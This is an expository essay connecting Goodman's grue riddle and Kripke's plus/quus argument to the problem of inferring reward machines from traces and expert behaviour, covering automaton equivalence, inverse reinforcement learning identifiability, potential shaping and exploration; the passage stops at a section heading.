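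The colour example makes the difficulty worse. Goodman's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) quotes, uses some future time t. "Grue" applies to things examined before t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. No emerald has to change colour to be grue. If every emerald examined so far is green, every one is also grue, so "all emeralds are grue" has as many instances as "all emeralds are green". But the two generalisations disagree about emeralds that nobody examines until after t. Since any other colour could replace blue in the definition, counting instances would support any prediction about the colour of those emeralds.

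Goodman argued that "grue" cannot be ruled out for mentioning a time, because whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words one starts with. He introduced a second word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to all others if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen".

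### Entrenchment

Goodman's own solution depends on how words have been used in the past. To project a predicate is to adopt a generalisation that uses it after checking only some of the cases. People have projected "green" often and "grue" almost never, so "green" is better entrenched. When two generalisations fit the evidence but conflict about the remaining cases, Goodman chooses the one whose predicates are much better entrenched. Entrenchment belongs to the class of things that a word picks out, so a French word for green shares it, and a new scientific term can inherit some from related older ones.

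Past success could not favor "green" over "grue", because until t every successful projection of "green" would have been an equally successful projection of "grue". Only the record of what people actually projected distinguishes the two, so the validity of an inference about emeralds depends on a fact about speakers. If earlier generations had talked of grue, it would have been right to project grue. Goodman accepted this, and held that categories are right because they are entrenched, not the other way round. His account therefore gives no reason to think that the next emerald is more likely to be green.

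### A bell in the coffee task

The same thing can happen to an automaton. Suppose the coffee task has an additional event b, for a bell that rings once, and the manager stands at the coffee machine until the bell and in the office after it. One detector recognises places and reports c or o. Another recognises people and reports x when the agent reaches the manager's location and y when it reaches the other place. So x means "c before the bell, o after", and y means the reverse.

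Compare two tasks. "Get a c" rewards every trace in which the agent has reached the coffee machine at least once, and "get an x" rewards every trace in which it has met the manager. Over c, o and b, the first task needs two states, because a c leads from the first state to the second and nothing else matters. Over x, y and b, the same task needs three:

| State | After x | After y | After b |
|---|---|---|---|
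| no coffee, before the bell | done | no change | no coffee, after the bell |
| no coffee, after the bell | no change | done | no change |
| done | done | done | done |

The first two states cannot merge, because x means a coffee before the bell and an office visit after it. The reverse holds for "get an x", which has two states over x, y and b and three over c, o and b.

If no recorded trace contains b, the two detectors produce the same record under different names, and both tasks fit it. A learner that looks for the fewest states will never return "get an x" if it reads c and o, because that task then needs a third state, and will never return "get a c" if it reads x and y.

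Counting states does not fully determine the machine in either vocabulary. Even if the record determines what c and o do in both states, it leaves the two transitions on b open, so four two-state machines remain. The bell might do nothing, cancel an earlier coffee, earn the reward by itself, or swap the two states. The convention that an unrecorded event changes nothing selects the first. But over x, y and b the same convention selects "get an x", so "the bell changes nothing" describes a different task in each vocabulary.

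A two-state machine that records whether the bell has rung can translate either vocabulary into the other, so a task that needs n states in one needs at most 2n in the other. This bound is too loose to decide between two states and three. A single attempt that continues past the bell would settle the choice, because bc earns a reward under "get a c" but not under "get an x". Without such an attempt, Goodman would ask which vocabulary people had used for earlier tasks.

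### Plus and quus

Goodman took it for granted that "green" means green. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke asks what makes that so. According to *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'* (1993), Goodman asks why we should not predict that grass will go on being grue, whereas Kripke asks how anyone can tell that I did not mean grue by "green" all along. If I did, I should now call the sky green.

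Kripke's main example is arithmetic. Suppose that a woman has only ever added numbers below 57, and someone asks her for 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should be 5, because in the past she used "plus" for a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum she has ever done fits quus as well as plus. The sceptic says she should answer 5 if she wants to go on using the word as she did before.

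The sceptic accepts her arithmetic and her memory, and allows her to know everything about her past behaviour and mental states. The sceptic then asks which of these facts makes it true that she meant plus. If there was no such fact in the past, there is none now either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, any candidate fact must settle that she meant plus and not some rival, and must show why 125 is what she *ought* to answer.

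She might reply that she learned to add x and y by counting out x marbles and y marbles, pushing the heaps together and counting the result. The sceptic then asks how she knows that by "count" she did not mean "quount", which gives 5 for any heap made by joining two heaps if either has 57 or more marbles. If she gives a rule for applying "count", she will need another rule for applying that one.

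Appealing to the simplicity of plus over quus does not help either. Simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact about which function a person means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) also reports an objection from Kripke and Crispin Wright that people know what they mean without inferring it as the best explanation of their past usage.

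### The sceptical solution

Kripke's Wittgenstein agrees with the sceptic that no fact makes "Jones means plus" true, but denies that meaning therefore disappears. He asks instead when people may say that Jones means plus, and how saying it is useful to them. They may say it when Jones's answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on easy sums, and when his mistakes are not bizarre. The practice is useful because, for example, a customer who asks for five apples needs a grocer who counts as she does. It also requires other people, because for someone who has lived alone on an island since birth, whatever seems right is right, and nothing would count as a mistake.

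Simon Blackburn objected that a community is in no better position than the islander. Its members will also do only finitely many sums, which fit both plus and a quus-like rule, and whatever seems right to all of them is right in the same empty sense. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker argued that following a rule requires a regular practice over time, which one person can have alone.

Paul Boghossian raises a more fundamental objection. The solution gives conditions under which it is correct to say "Jones means plus". Some fact must make these the conditions, rather than a variant that agrees with them until next year and then changes. But according to the solution, there are no facts of that kind.

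### Dispositions and natural properties

Other philosophers look for the missing fact, often in a disposition. On this view, the woman means plus because she *would* have answered 125 if anyone had asked. Kripke raises three problems. First, her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies, and a function that differs from plus only for those numbers fits everything she is disposed to do. Second, people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and on this view she has correctly computed some other function. Third, a disposition describes what she will say but not what she should say, which meaning plus determines.

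Blackburn answered the first problem by comparing the person doing addition to a glass. A glass is fragile in infinitely many places, including Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there. Boghossian replied that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same sort of object, whereas a person who could add the longest numbers would need something like a brain the size of the universe. We learn as little about her from the fact that such a creature would give the sum as from the fact that, with the same brain, she would beat Magnus Carlsen at chess.

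Jared Warren (2020) tries to deal with error by counting only normal situations, in which the speaker is clear-headed and nothing interferes with her thinking. On his account, she means plus if, in such situations, she nearly always gives the sum and the proportion of other answers shrinks towards zero as she does more additions. An obvious objection, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that if she meant some quus-like function, these answers would be consistent mistakes, and it is hard to see how to exclude that without stipulating that she means plus.

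David Lewis (1983) accepted the naive answer that adding is going on in the same way when the numbers get big and quadding is not, and that nothing in the woman amounts to an intention to do different things in different cases. For this he needed some properties to be objectively more natural than others, regardless of anyone's language. Quadding is "worse by a disjunction", so it is less eligible than adding as a meaning, and grue is less eligible than green for the same reason.

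Lewis's appeal to naturalness is the most direct reply to both puzzles, but it depends on a ranking that nobody has written down. Boghossian sees no single notion of naturalness that covers both colours and mathematical functions. It is also unclear why a speaker should have any special authority about what she means if the structure of the world decides it. In the bell example, Lewis would have to say whether visiting a coffee machine is more natural than meeting the manager, and I doubt that physics or common sense settles the question.

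### Convergence and changes of mind

Goodman and Lewis both looked for a basis for ranking green above grue. Formal learning theory, which grew out of work by Hilary Putnam and by Gold in the 1960s, instead ranks methods of inquiry by how they would perform on every sequence of observations that might occur.

Schulte (2001), in *Means-Ends Epistemology*, considers an inquirer who examines emeralds one at a time. The candidate hypotheses are "all green" and, for every number t, "all grue(t)", which says that the emeralds are green before the t-th and blue from then on. Exactly one candidate is true. A method is reliable if it eventually settles on the true candidate, whichever that is, as in Gold's identification in the limit.

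The natural rule, which is reliable, conjectures "all green" until a blue emerald turns up at some time t, and "all grue(t)" from then on. The "gruesome" rule always conjectures that the next emerald will be the first blue one. It is not reliable, because if all emeralds are green, it never conjectures "all green".

Reliability alone does not get very far, because it allows a method to do anything it likes for a while. A rule that conjectures grue(100) until it has seen the hundredth emerald, and follows the natural rule after that, is also reliable. Wesley Salmon had made this complaint about an earlier argument of the same kind by Hans Reichenbach. Kevin Kelly, Schulte and others therefore also count how often a method may have to change its mind:

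1. The natural rule changes its mind at most once, when the first blue emerald appears.
2. Suppose that a reliable rule conjectures grue(t) after seeing only green emeralds. If the emeralds stay green, it must switch to "all green" sooner or later, or it would never settle on the truth. That is one change.
3. After the switch, the next emerald may be blue, which forces a second change.

So every reliable rule that ever projects grue from green emeralds risks two changes of mind when one is enough. A cautious rule could avoid the second change by making no conjecture for the first ten emeralds, but it would reach the truth later than the natural rule if all emeralds are green, and no sooner if they are not. Schulte concludes that the natural rule is best for an inquirer who wants to reach the truth quickly and with few changes of mind.

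The argument gives no reason to think that emeralds are probably green. *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference* (Schulte, 2005) stresses that the argument also does not depend on vocabulary. A speaker of grue and bleen would describe the conjectures in different words but count the same changes of conjecture. The argument singles out "all green" because of its place among the possible sequences. Given the list of candidates, a blue emerald at time t proves grue(t), but no number of green emeralds proves "all green".

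### Which possibilities, which question

The method's advice depends on the list of candidates. Schulte and David Chart have both discussed versions of the riddle in which the method favours grue. The table gives four lists and, for each, the opening conjectures that a reliable rule can make without risking a second change of mind.

| Candidates | Opening conjectures that risk only one change |
|---|---|
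| all green; grue(t) for every t | all green |
| all green; grue(5) | either |
| all green; grue(1) to grue(10) | all green or grue(10) |
| all green; grue(5); and, for every s above 5, green before the fifth, blue until the s-th, then green again | grue(5) |

In the third case, grue(10) does as well as "all green" because no remaining candidate can force a second change after the tenth emerald. In the last case, an inquirer who starts with "all green" may have to switch to grue(5) at the fifth emerald and again when the colour changes back, while one who starts with grue(5) needs at most one change. For speakers of grue and bleen, with t set at the fifth emerald, the candidates in the last case are that all emeralds are grue, or that they are grue up to some point and bleen afterwards. This list has the same form as the first row, with grue and bleen in place of green and blue.

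The preference for green also depends on the question. If the candidates are those in the first row but the inquirer only wants to know whether grue(5) is true, starting with "yes" and starting with "no" each risk one change of answer, so green is no longer preferred.

A critic can fairly say that the bias now comes from the list of possibilities instead of the vocabulary. Schulte is open about this dependence. The theory covers how best to reach an answer given the inquirer's question and background knowledge, but not which possibilities should be on the list.

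The bell example is the second row of the table when the only candidates are "get a c" and "get an x". A learner that starts with either task changes its hypothesis at most once, after the first trace that tells them apart, so the theory gives no reason to prefer one starting task over the other. If every attempt ends before the bell, no trace tells them apart, and a learner that started with the wrong task keeps it.

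## When different reward machines express the same objective

"Get a c" and "get an x" are different tasks because they classify the trace bc differently. But if the bell can never ring, an agent earns the same reward under both whatever it does, so learning the wrong one does no harm. Many automata that fit the same sample differ only in ways like this, so the number of objectives consistent with a sample depends on which machines count as equivalent.

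### Three kinds of equivalence

There are three useful standards, from strictest to loosest:

- Two DFAs are *language-equivalent* if they accept exactly the same traces. For reward machines, the counterpart is giving the same reward after every event of every trace.
- Two machines are *equivalent on attainable traces* in an environment if they give the same rewards on every trace that some behaviour can produce there.
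- Two machines are *policy-equivalent* in an environment if they make the same behaviour optimal there.

Two machines that are equivalent under one standard are also equivalent under any looser one, but they may differ under a stricter one. In the coffee example, the 54 three-state DFAs all differ under the first standard. Under the second, they form six groups, one for each objective, if the episode ends at the reward.

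Suppose also that the coffee machine works only once, so no trace contains two coffees. Four objectives then remain, one in which an early office visit doesn't count as coffee and three in which it does. In those three, the agent can be in the *holding* state with the coffee machine still unused, and can then get its first real coffee. That coffee can change nothing, cancel the order or earn the reward, and the traces oc and oco distinguish the three cases.

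On some maps these four objectives lead to the same plan. Take a circular corridor of five squares: the start, the coffee machine, the office and two empty squares. The agent moves one square per step and prefers an earlier reward. It can reach the office in two steps past the coffee machine or in three steps the other way round. None of the four objectives gives a reward before the first office visit, and all of them reward co, so the best plan from the start is always to walk past the coffee machine into the office. (If the machine worked more than once and the office were more than two steps beyond it, the objective that rewards cc would favour stepping off the machine and back on.)

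Swapping the coffee machine and the office gives a new map on which the four objectives again lead to different routes. The table lists the places the agent visits after leaving the start.

| Early office visit | First coffee after it | Best plan on the old map | Best plan on the new map |
|---|---|---|---|
| does nothing | is needed for the delivery (the true task) | coffee machine, office | office, coffee machine, office |
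| counts as coffee | changes nothing | coffee machine, office | office, coffee machine, office; or office, start, office |
| counts as coffee | cancels the order | coffee machine, office | office, start, office |
| counts as coffee | earns the reward | coffee machine, office | office, coffee machine |

### Testing two machines

A program can test whether two DFAs are language-equivalent by running them in parallel. It begins with the pair of start states, applies each event to both machines, and repeats this for every new pair of states it reaches. If only one state in a pair accepts, the events that led there form a distinguishing trace, on which the two machines disagree. If the program finds no such pair after checking all the reachable ones, the languages are the same.

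For example, the trace cco distinguishes the true coffee task from the objective in which a second coffee cancels the first. Both machines move to *holding* on the first c. On the second c, the true machine stays in *holding* and the other returns to *start*. The o then takes the true machine to *done* and leaves the other in *start*.

To test equivalence on attainable traces, the program adds the environment as a third component. If the coffee machine works only once, the environment needs one state for before it is used and one for after, and the second state has no transition on c. The program then never reaches the step where the two reward machines give different rewards, so they are equivalent on attainable traces.

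The same construction bounds the length of a distinguishing trace. If a trace passes through the same triple (environment state, state of the first machine, state of the second) twice, we can cut out the events in between and the trace will still end in the same triple. A shortest distinguishing trace therefore has at most as many steps as there are triples. For a grid of 16 squares and two four-state machines, that is 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 steps.

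Xu and colleagues prove a much larger bound. They turn each reward machine A into a DFA that reads pairs of an event and a reward and moves to a rejecting state if the reward is wrong, which takes |A| + 1 states. They also build a DFA that accepts exactly the attainable traces. This can take 2 to the power |M| states, where |M| is the number of environment states, because the same events can occur on several different paths. Combining these gives a distinguishing trace of at most

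2^|M| · (|A₁| + |A₂| + 2) − 1

steps, or 655,359 for the same grid and machines. Building a DFA for the environment is unnecessary if the aim is only to find one distinguishing trace, since a single path through the grid can produce it.

Xu and colleagues need the bound for their convergence proof. If episodes are long enough to include every distinguishing trace up to this length, their learner almost surely ends with an optimal policy and a machine equivalent to the true one on attainable traces. Their driving experiment used episodes of only 100 steps. In one typical run, the final machine differed from the true one but was equivalent to it on every attainable trace.

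Policy equivalence takes more work to test, because machines that give different rewards can still lead to the same behaviour. One can test it by computing the optimal policy for each machine and comparing the two policies at every reachable triple. Shehab and colleagues' 2026 method stops querying when only one machine remains, up to renaming. They suggest that it could stop earlier if it could check that all remaining candidates are policy-equivalent, but leave this to future work.

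### Inferring a machine from behaviour alone

An earlier version of their method, in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), aims for policy equivalence. The learner never observes the reward. It knows the map, the event on each square, and the probability that the expert takes each action on each square after each attainable history of events. The expert maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, so it takes every possible path with nonzero probability.

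Two machines are policy-equivalent in this setting if such an expert would act the same way under both after every attainable history. This is stricter than having the same best plan from the start. On the old map, the expert sometimes walks the long way round and enters the office without coffee. It then tends to go on to the coffee machine under the true task, but to turn back under the objective in which a real coffee cancels the order.

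As in the 2026 method, a SAT solver searches for a machine that separates every pair of histories after which the expert acts differently on the same square. It tries machines with one state, then two, and so on. The learner then uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to find transition rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal.

The 2026 paper takes its bound on history length, |S| · u² for |S| squares and at most u states, from this earlier work. The earlier work's main theorem is that if the learner knows the expert's behaviour after all histories up to that length, it returns a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one.

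The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the learned machine fits everything up to this length but fails on a longer pair of histories. Both histories end on the same square with the learned machine in the same state, but the expert acts differently after each. Run the map, the true machine and the learned machine in parallel along each history. There are at most |S| · u² triples of their states, so cutting out loops shortens both histories to the permitted length without changing their final triples. The expert's behaviour depends only on its square and the true machine's state, so it still acts differently after the shortened histories. The learned machine still ends in the same state after both, which is a contradiction because the learner requires it to separate every such pair up to the permitted length.

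In four experiments, the solver found the answers below from much shorter histories. In the block tasks, each arrangement of the blocks corresponds to a square.

| Task | Squares or arrangements | States in the true machine | Bound | History length used | Machines that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms in order | 16 | 4 | 256 | 6 | 6, all renamings of the true one |
| The same, with hallways between the rooms | 9 | 4 | 144 | 9 | only renamings of the true one |
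| Build three block arrangements in order | 60 | 3 | 540 | 9 | 2, both renamings of the true one |
| Build two arrangements and avoid a third | 60 | 4 | 960 | 8 | more than 1,000 |

The hallways require longer histories because the agent now needs at least five events, rather than three, to bring the machine to its last state.

Shehab and colleagues added the assumption that immediately repeating an event has no further effect, which reduced the patrol calculation from 168,341 pairs to 7,264. Their solver found the same machine without this assumption, but in other tasks such an assumption can determine which machine is found. Applied to the coffee traces, it would rule out all but the true task among the six objectives, because under each of the others an immediate second coffee or office visit has a further effect.

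*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), the journal version, extends the results to learners that have only demonstrations and adds tests on a robotic arm and on data from experiments with mice.

### Success and failure in one state

The smallest machine is smaller than the true one only in the fourth experiment, where a robot moves three coloured blocks between three piles, always taking the top block. It should build arrangement a and then arrangement b without passing through arrangement d. The true machine has one state before a, one between a and b, one for success and one for failure. The robot receives a reward of 1 at every step after success. Passing through d gives a reward of 0.2 immediately and nothing afterwards.

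Once the robot has succeeded or failed, its actions no longer affect its reward, so the expert acts completely at random in both cases. If I is any other arrangement, the history a, I, b ends in success and a, I, d, b ends in failure, but the expert behaves identically after both. So no pair of histories shows that the success and failure states must be distinct.

With four states allowed, more than 1,000 machines fit histories of up to eight events, because three states are enough and the behaviour does not determine how the fourth is used. With three states, only one machine fits, apart from renamings, and it puts success and failure in the same state.

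We can infer from the expert's behaviour that b is better than d, because its choices before reaching either one depend on their values, but we can't infer when the reward arrives. With the experiments' discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward n steps in the future counts 0.9ⁿ times as much as an immediate one, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. A three-state machine can give a reward of 10 once for reaching b, 0.2 once for passing through d, and nothing afterwards, without changing the expert's behaviour.

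Whether the lost distinction matters depends on how the machine will be used. The smaller machine is enough to train another robot in the same block world, but its final state no longer records whether the robot succeeded. Similarly, Skalse (2025) explains in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an inferred reward must match the demonstrator's intentions as closely as possible if it is meant to explain what the demonstrator wants, but need not match them if it only helps to imitate the demonstrator.

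### The same ambiguity in ordinary rewards

Replacing 1 per step with a single payment of 10 is an example of potential shaping, which also affects ordinary reward functions that have no memory. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′. Over a whole episode these additions cancel, apart from a constant that depends only on the starting state, as long as Φ is zero wherever an episode can end. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

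In the block task, setting Φ to 10 in the success state and 0 elsewhere makes the reward 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 on success and 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 at every later step. The failure state also gives zero reward, so the two states can merge.

Shaping can make a machine appear to have a different goal. In the coffee task with γ = 0.9, if Φ is 1 in the *holding* state and 0 elsewhere, the shaped machine gives a reward of 0.9 for picking up the coffee, a penalty of 0.1 for each further step the agent carries it, and no reward for delivering it. Every plan has the same discounted total as before shaping. If the agent picks up the coffee and never delivers it, the discounted penalties exactly cancel the reward for picking it up.

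*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes to a reward function cannot be detected from each kind of data, even with unlimited data. The paper treats a data source as a function f from reward functions to observations, so the data cannot distinguish R₁ from R₂ if f(R₁) = f(R₂). It treats a use of the inferred reward as another function g, such as one that returns an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

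| What the learner observes | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | any change that keeps exactly the same actions optimal |
| The action probabilities of a partly random expert | potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average |
| The total reward of every possible episode | potential shaping with Φ = 0 at the start, and any change to moves that the agent can never make |

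The partly random expert reveals more than the perfect one, because how often it takes a worse action depends on how much worse the action is. If the reward for a delivery were 2 instead of 1, the best plan would stay the same, but the partly random expert would take fewer detours. The last row is the counterpart to attainable traces, since no episode can reveal the reward for a move that never happens.

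### Moving to a new environment

Except for potential shaping, these ambiguities are mostly harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose an agent stepping off the coffee machine lands on the next square nine times out of ten and slips sideways otherwise. A reward function that gives −1 for the normal step and +9 for a slip averages 0, so it doesn't affect an expert's behavior. On a wetter floor, where the agent slips half the time, the average is 4, and an agent trained on this reward would keep returning to the coffee machine to step off it again.

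Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. Wherever the outcome probabilities of an action change, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any average in the new environment. Their result depends on rewards that vary with the outcome of an action. A reward machine's rewards vary with the outcome only through events, so a machine could reward slipping only if the detector's output were different on the square where the agent lands. Such errors are therefore more limited for reward machines than for arbitrary reward functions.

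*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same distinction for rewards that have the same optimal policies in one environment. These rewards still agree if the agent starts somewhere else, since an optimal policy is optimal from every state. No standard model of the demonstrator can guarantee that they still agree after a change in how actions work or in the discount factor. Agreement on a single plan is weaker, because it can fail when only the starting point changes. On the old coffee map, moving the agent's starting point to the empty square next to the office separates the four objectives, just as the swap did.

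In the shaped reward machine for the coffee task, the shaping rewards cancel only if γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.95, later penalties count for more. If the office is 14 or more steps from the coffee machine, the penalties for carrying the coffee outweigh the 0.9 reward for picking it up, and the best plan is never to pick up the coffee. The original reward machine, which rewards only delivery, would still make the trip worthwhile.

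Observing an expert in several environments reduces the ambiguity. If an expert showed all its best plans on the new coffee map, we could tell which of the four objectives it had. We could not learn the effect of getting a second coffee before delivering the first from either map, because the coffee machine works only once on both.

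## Traces collected by a policy

The environment limits which traces can occur, and the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, determines which of those are recorded. The policy may depend on a machine inferred from earlier traces, so a mistake in the machine can affect which traces the agent collects next.

### An agent that always fetches coffee first

Suppose an agent always reaches the coffee machine before the office and notes the reward after each event. From a successful attempt, it learns that ε and c are negative and co is positive. These labels form the coffee sample without the trace o.

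As the first section noted, without o, a two-state machine that rewards any visit to the office fits the sample. A one-state machine cannot fit because the labels differ, and no other two-state machine fits if the episode ends at the reward. An exact solver would therefore return this machine, which does not require coffee, without having to break a tie.

More attempts by the same agent do not help, because the reward always arrives at the first o, as the two-state machine also predicts.

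Sometimes a trace is missing because the map makes it impossible. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2021) shows an office grid on which the agent cannot reach the office without crossing the coffee machine, and the automaton inferred from it leaves out the coffee. The error has no effect on that map, because the inferred and true automata agree on every attainable trace. If the trace o (reaching the office without coffee) is missing because of the agent's policy instead, the map still allows it, and the error matters as soon as the agent acts on the inferred automaton.

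Furelos-Blanco and colleagues train on a set of randomly generated maps, running one episode on each in turn, and infer a single automaton from all the traces. A map with an open route to the office can supply the missing failure, but random placement does not guarantee that the set includes such a map. Parac and colleagues point to another remedy, by Hasanbeig and colleagues, which generates traces that the inferred machine rewards but the environment cannot produce, labels them negative and infers the machine again. On the map with the coffee machine in the way, this would restore the coffee requirement. But it would also add that requirement if the true task were only to reach the office, because the method assumes that impossible traces are negative.

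### Relearning when a trace contradicts the machine

Xu and colleagues' method alternates between acting and inferring a reward machine. The agent starts with an arbitrary machine and keeps, for each machine state, estimates of the future reward that each action brings. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability it picks an action at random. After each episode, the method compares the rewards received with those the machine gives for the same events. If they differ, it adds the trace to the sample, infers a smallest machine consistent with the whole sample, and resets the estimates. Otherwise it discards the trace.

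Suppose the first machine for the coffee task never gives a reward. The agent may enter the office many times without coffee, but the program stores none of these failures because the machine predicts them correctly. The first delivery, co, contradicts the machine, and the program infers the two-state machine that rewards any office visit. The agent then walks straight into the office and earns nothing. The program adds o to the sample, which now contains exactly the four labelled traces of the coffee sample. The next machine has three states and expresses one of the six objectives that fit these traces.

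If episodes can be long enough, the convergence theorem from the last section guarantees that this loop almost surely ends with an optimal policy and a machine equivalent to the true one on attainable traces.

The proof has three parts:

1. At every step, each action has a probability of at least ε divided by the number of actions. Every attainable trace that fits into an episode therefore has a positive probability in each episode, and the agent almost surely produces it sooner or later.
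2. The sample only grows, and the true machine always fits it. The inferred machines therefore never have more states than the true one, and none of them comes back after a contradiction. There are finitely many machines of that size, so the machine eventually stops changing.
3. If the final machine were wrong on an attainable trace, it would also be wrong on one short enough to fit into an episode. The agent would eventually produce that trace and trigger another change.

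Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use the second argument for their own learner. Automata with at most three states and two events recognize 1,054 languages, so at most 1,053 corrections are possible. This bound does not limit how long the agent may wait for the next correction.

The theorem assumes that exploration continues indefinitely and that each inferred machine is as small as possible. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues replaced exact inference with a version of RPNI, which runs in polynomial time but loses the theorem's guarantee. They report that the policies usually still converged to optimal ones.

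### Which mistakes the agent discovers

A corridor has six squares, with the coffee machine first, then three empty squares, the start and the office. The agent prefers an earlier reward, and the true task is the coffee task. The table shows what happens when the agent acts on each machine that fits the coffee sample.

| Early office visit | Second coffee | The agent's plan | Steps to the predicted reward | Outcome |
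|---|---|---|---|---|
| does nothing | does nothing (the true task) | co | 9 | reward arrives |
| does nothing | cancels the first | co | 9 | reward arrives |
| does nothing | earns the reward | cc | 6 | no reward, so the agent relearns |
| counts as coffee | any of the three effects | oo | 3 | no reward, so the agent relearns |

Four of the five wrong machines over-generalise by rewarding a trace that the task does not reward. The agent pursues that trace because it is the quickest way to a reward under the machine. With ε = 0.1 and two possible moves, the agent follows its policy at each step with probability 0.95. It therefore completes the three-step plan oo without a detour in 86% of attempts, and completing it once is enough to refute the machine.

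The machine in which a second coffee cancels the first is under-generalised, because the task rewards cco and this machine does not. The agent has no reason to try cco. If it steps back onto the coffee machine by accident, its policy is to collect a third coffee and then deliver, and this machine and the correct one both reward that. To expose the error, it must step back and then walk to the office, which takes five steps against its policy. Each such step makes the trace about 0.05/0.95 = 1/19 as likely, so the agent records a contradiction in roughly one attempt in 2.5 million (19⁵).

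This error barely affects the agent's performance in the corridor, but the same mechanism can preserve a more harmful one. Suppose that an early office visit counts as coffee, and the learner has settled on the ordinary coffee task, which fits the same four traces. The agent walks nine steps for each reward, although it could earn one in three by entering the office, stepping out and entering again. Its plan works every time, so it sees no contradiction. An exploring agent finds the shortcut in about one attempt in 361, since it takes only two steps against the policy, but an agent that has stopped exploring never finds it.

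The argument does not depend on the corridor. Let V_M(π) be the value of plan π according to the learned machine and V_T(π) its true value. The agent chooses the plan π with the highest V_M. If its attempts never contradict the machine, then V_T(π) = V_M(π). Any plan π′ that is truly better must satisfy

V_T(π′) > V_T(π) = V_M(π) ≥ V_M(π′),

so the machine undervalues π′. An agent that sees its true rewards and meets no more contradictions can therefore lose out only through a reward that its machine wrongly denies.

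Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, prove a general version for agents that never explore on purpose. They define a decoy as a model whose best action is not truly the best, but which gives the correct value for that action. The coffee task is a decoy for the task in which an early office visit counts as coffee, but not the reverse. They assume that rewards are noisy and that the agent has tried each action once. If the agent's set of possible models contains a decoy, the agent has a positive, possibly very small, probability of taking the decoy's best action forever. If the set contains no decoy, the agent's total expected loss grows only logarithmically with time.

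Their theory also covers agents that meet varying situations, such as different maps. This variation is enough for greedy choice to succeed when rewards depend linearly on known features, but greedy choice fails on almost every problem if we assume only that similar situations have similar rewards. Varied maps are therefore a sensible precaution, but they do not replace exploration.

Published experiments on learning reward machines are consistent with this pattern but do not test it directly, because they mostly measure reward, which a harmless denial does not lower. The agents of Xu and colleagues reached optimal behaviour on four office tasks within 150,000 steps, so no denial that lowered reward can have remained. Their robots also slipped sideways at random, which added some exploration that their policies did not choose.

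Parac and colleagues describe a denial that the agent did overcome. A random agent breaks decorations more often than it delivers coffee, and in one version of their method the first machine contained only the penalty for breaking them. The agent learned to avoid the decorations, and its traces then became more informative about the coffee. This fits the argument above, because a machine that gives no reward leaves the agent without a preferred plan, so it may still deliver coffee by chance.

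### Traces generated from the current machine

In the loop of Xu and colleagues, stored traces stay in the sample permanently. Parac and colleagues (October 2026) cannot treat traces this way because their event detectors make mistakes. They give each trace a weight, and the learner may leave a trace unexplained if that allows a simpler machine. Once the policy exploits its machine and keeps to near-optimal paths, failures and alternative routes become rare in the traces, and the learner may treat them as detector errors.

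Their remedy is to add traces generated from the current machine. The program lists every path from the start state to success or failure, takes every subsequence of each path, and labels each subsequence as the machine would. For the coffee machine, the path "coffee, then office" yields co as a success, and c and o as incomplete attempts. The trace o, which prevents the program from dropping the coffee requirement, thus stays in the sample even if the agent never again enters the office without coffee.

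Parac and colleagues tested the remedy on a task in which an agent must touch a red, a green, a blue and a cyan ball in that order, among twelve moving balls, with detections that are right 80% of the time. One version gave generated traces a weight of 0.25 relative to recorded ones, and the other discarded them. The version with generated traces learned substantially faster. They report this result only for this task and only as learning curves, without summary figures. They chose the weight of 0.25, the smallest of the four values considered, through a search on the coffee task.

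Generated traces can in principle also preserve mistakes, but the curves show only reward, so they can't be used to check this. Suppose the true task rewards any office visit, but early false detections led the learner to require coffee. The program now generates o as an unrewarded trace. No attempt ever produced that label, and the agent has no reason to test it. If exploration eventually yields a rewarded o, the learner has to weigh this trace against the generated ones. Four generated copies count as much as one recorded trace, before a further adjustment that balances successes, failures and incomplete attempts.

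Weighted traces also remove the guarantee that relearning ends. Parac and colleagues give an example in which the task rewards reaching either of two rooms, A and B, and the agent visits them alternately. The recorded traces have a total weight of 10, and each transition in the machine adds a penalty of 6. A machine that covers both rooms has a penalty of 12, while one that ignores the rarer room has a penalty of at most 11, from 6 for its transition and at most 5 for the traces it fails to explain. The learner therefore switches between "reach A" and "reach B" forever and never learns "reach either". The number of new traces required for a switch grows to 7 by the tenth machine and about 500 million by the hundredth.

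Parac and colleagues consider endless switching unlikely in practice, partly because trained policies follow a narrow range of paths. But if an agent always goes to A, the switching would stop only because the agent no longer records visits to B, and the machine it settles on would still be wrong.

### Learning from a fixed record

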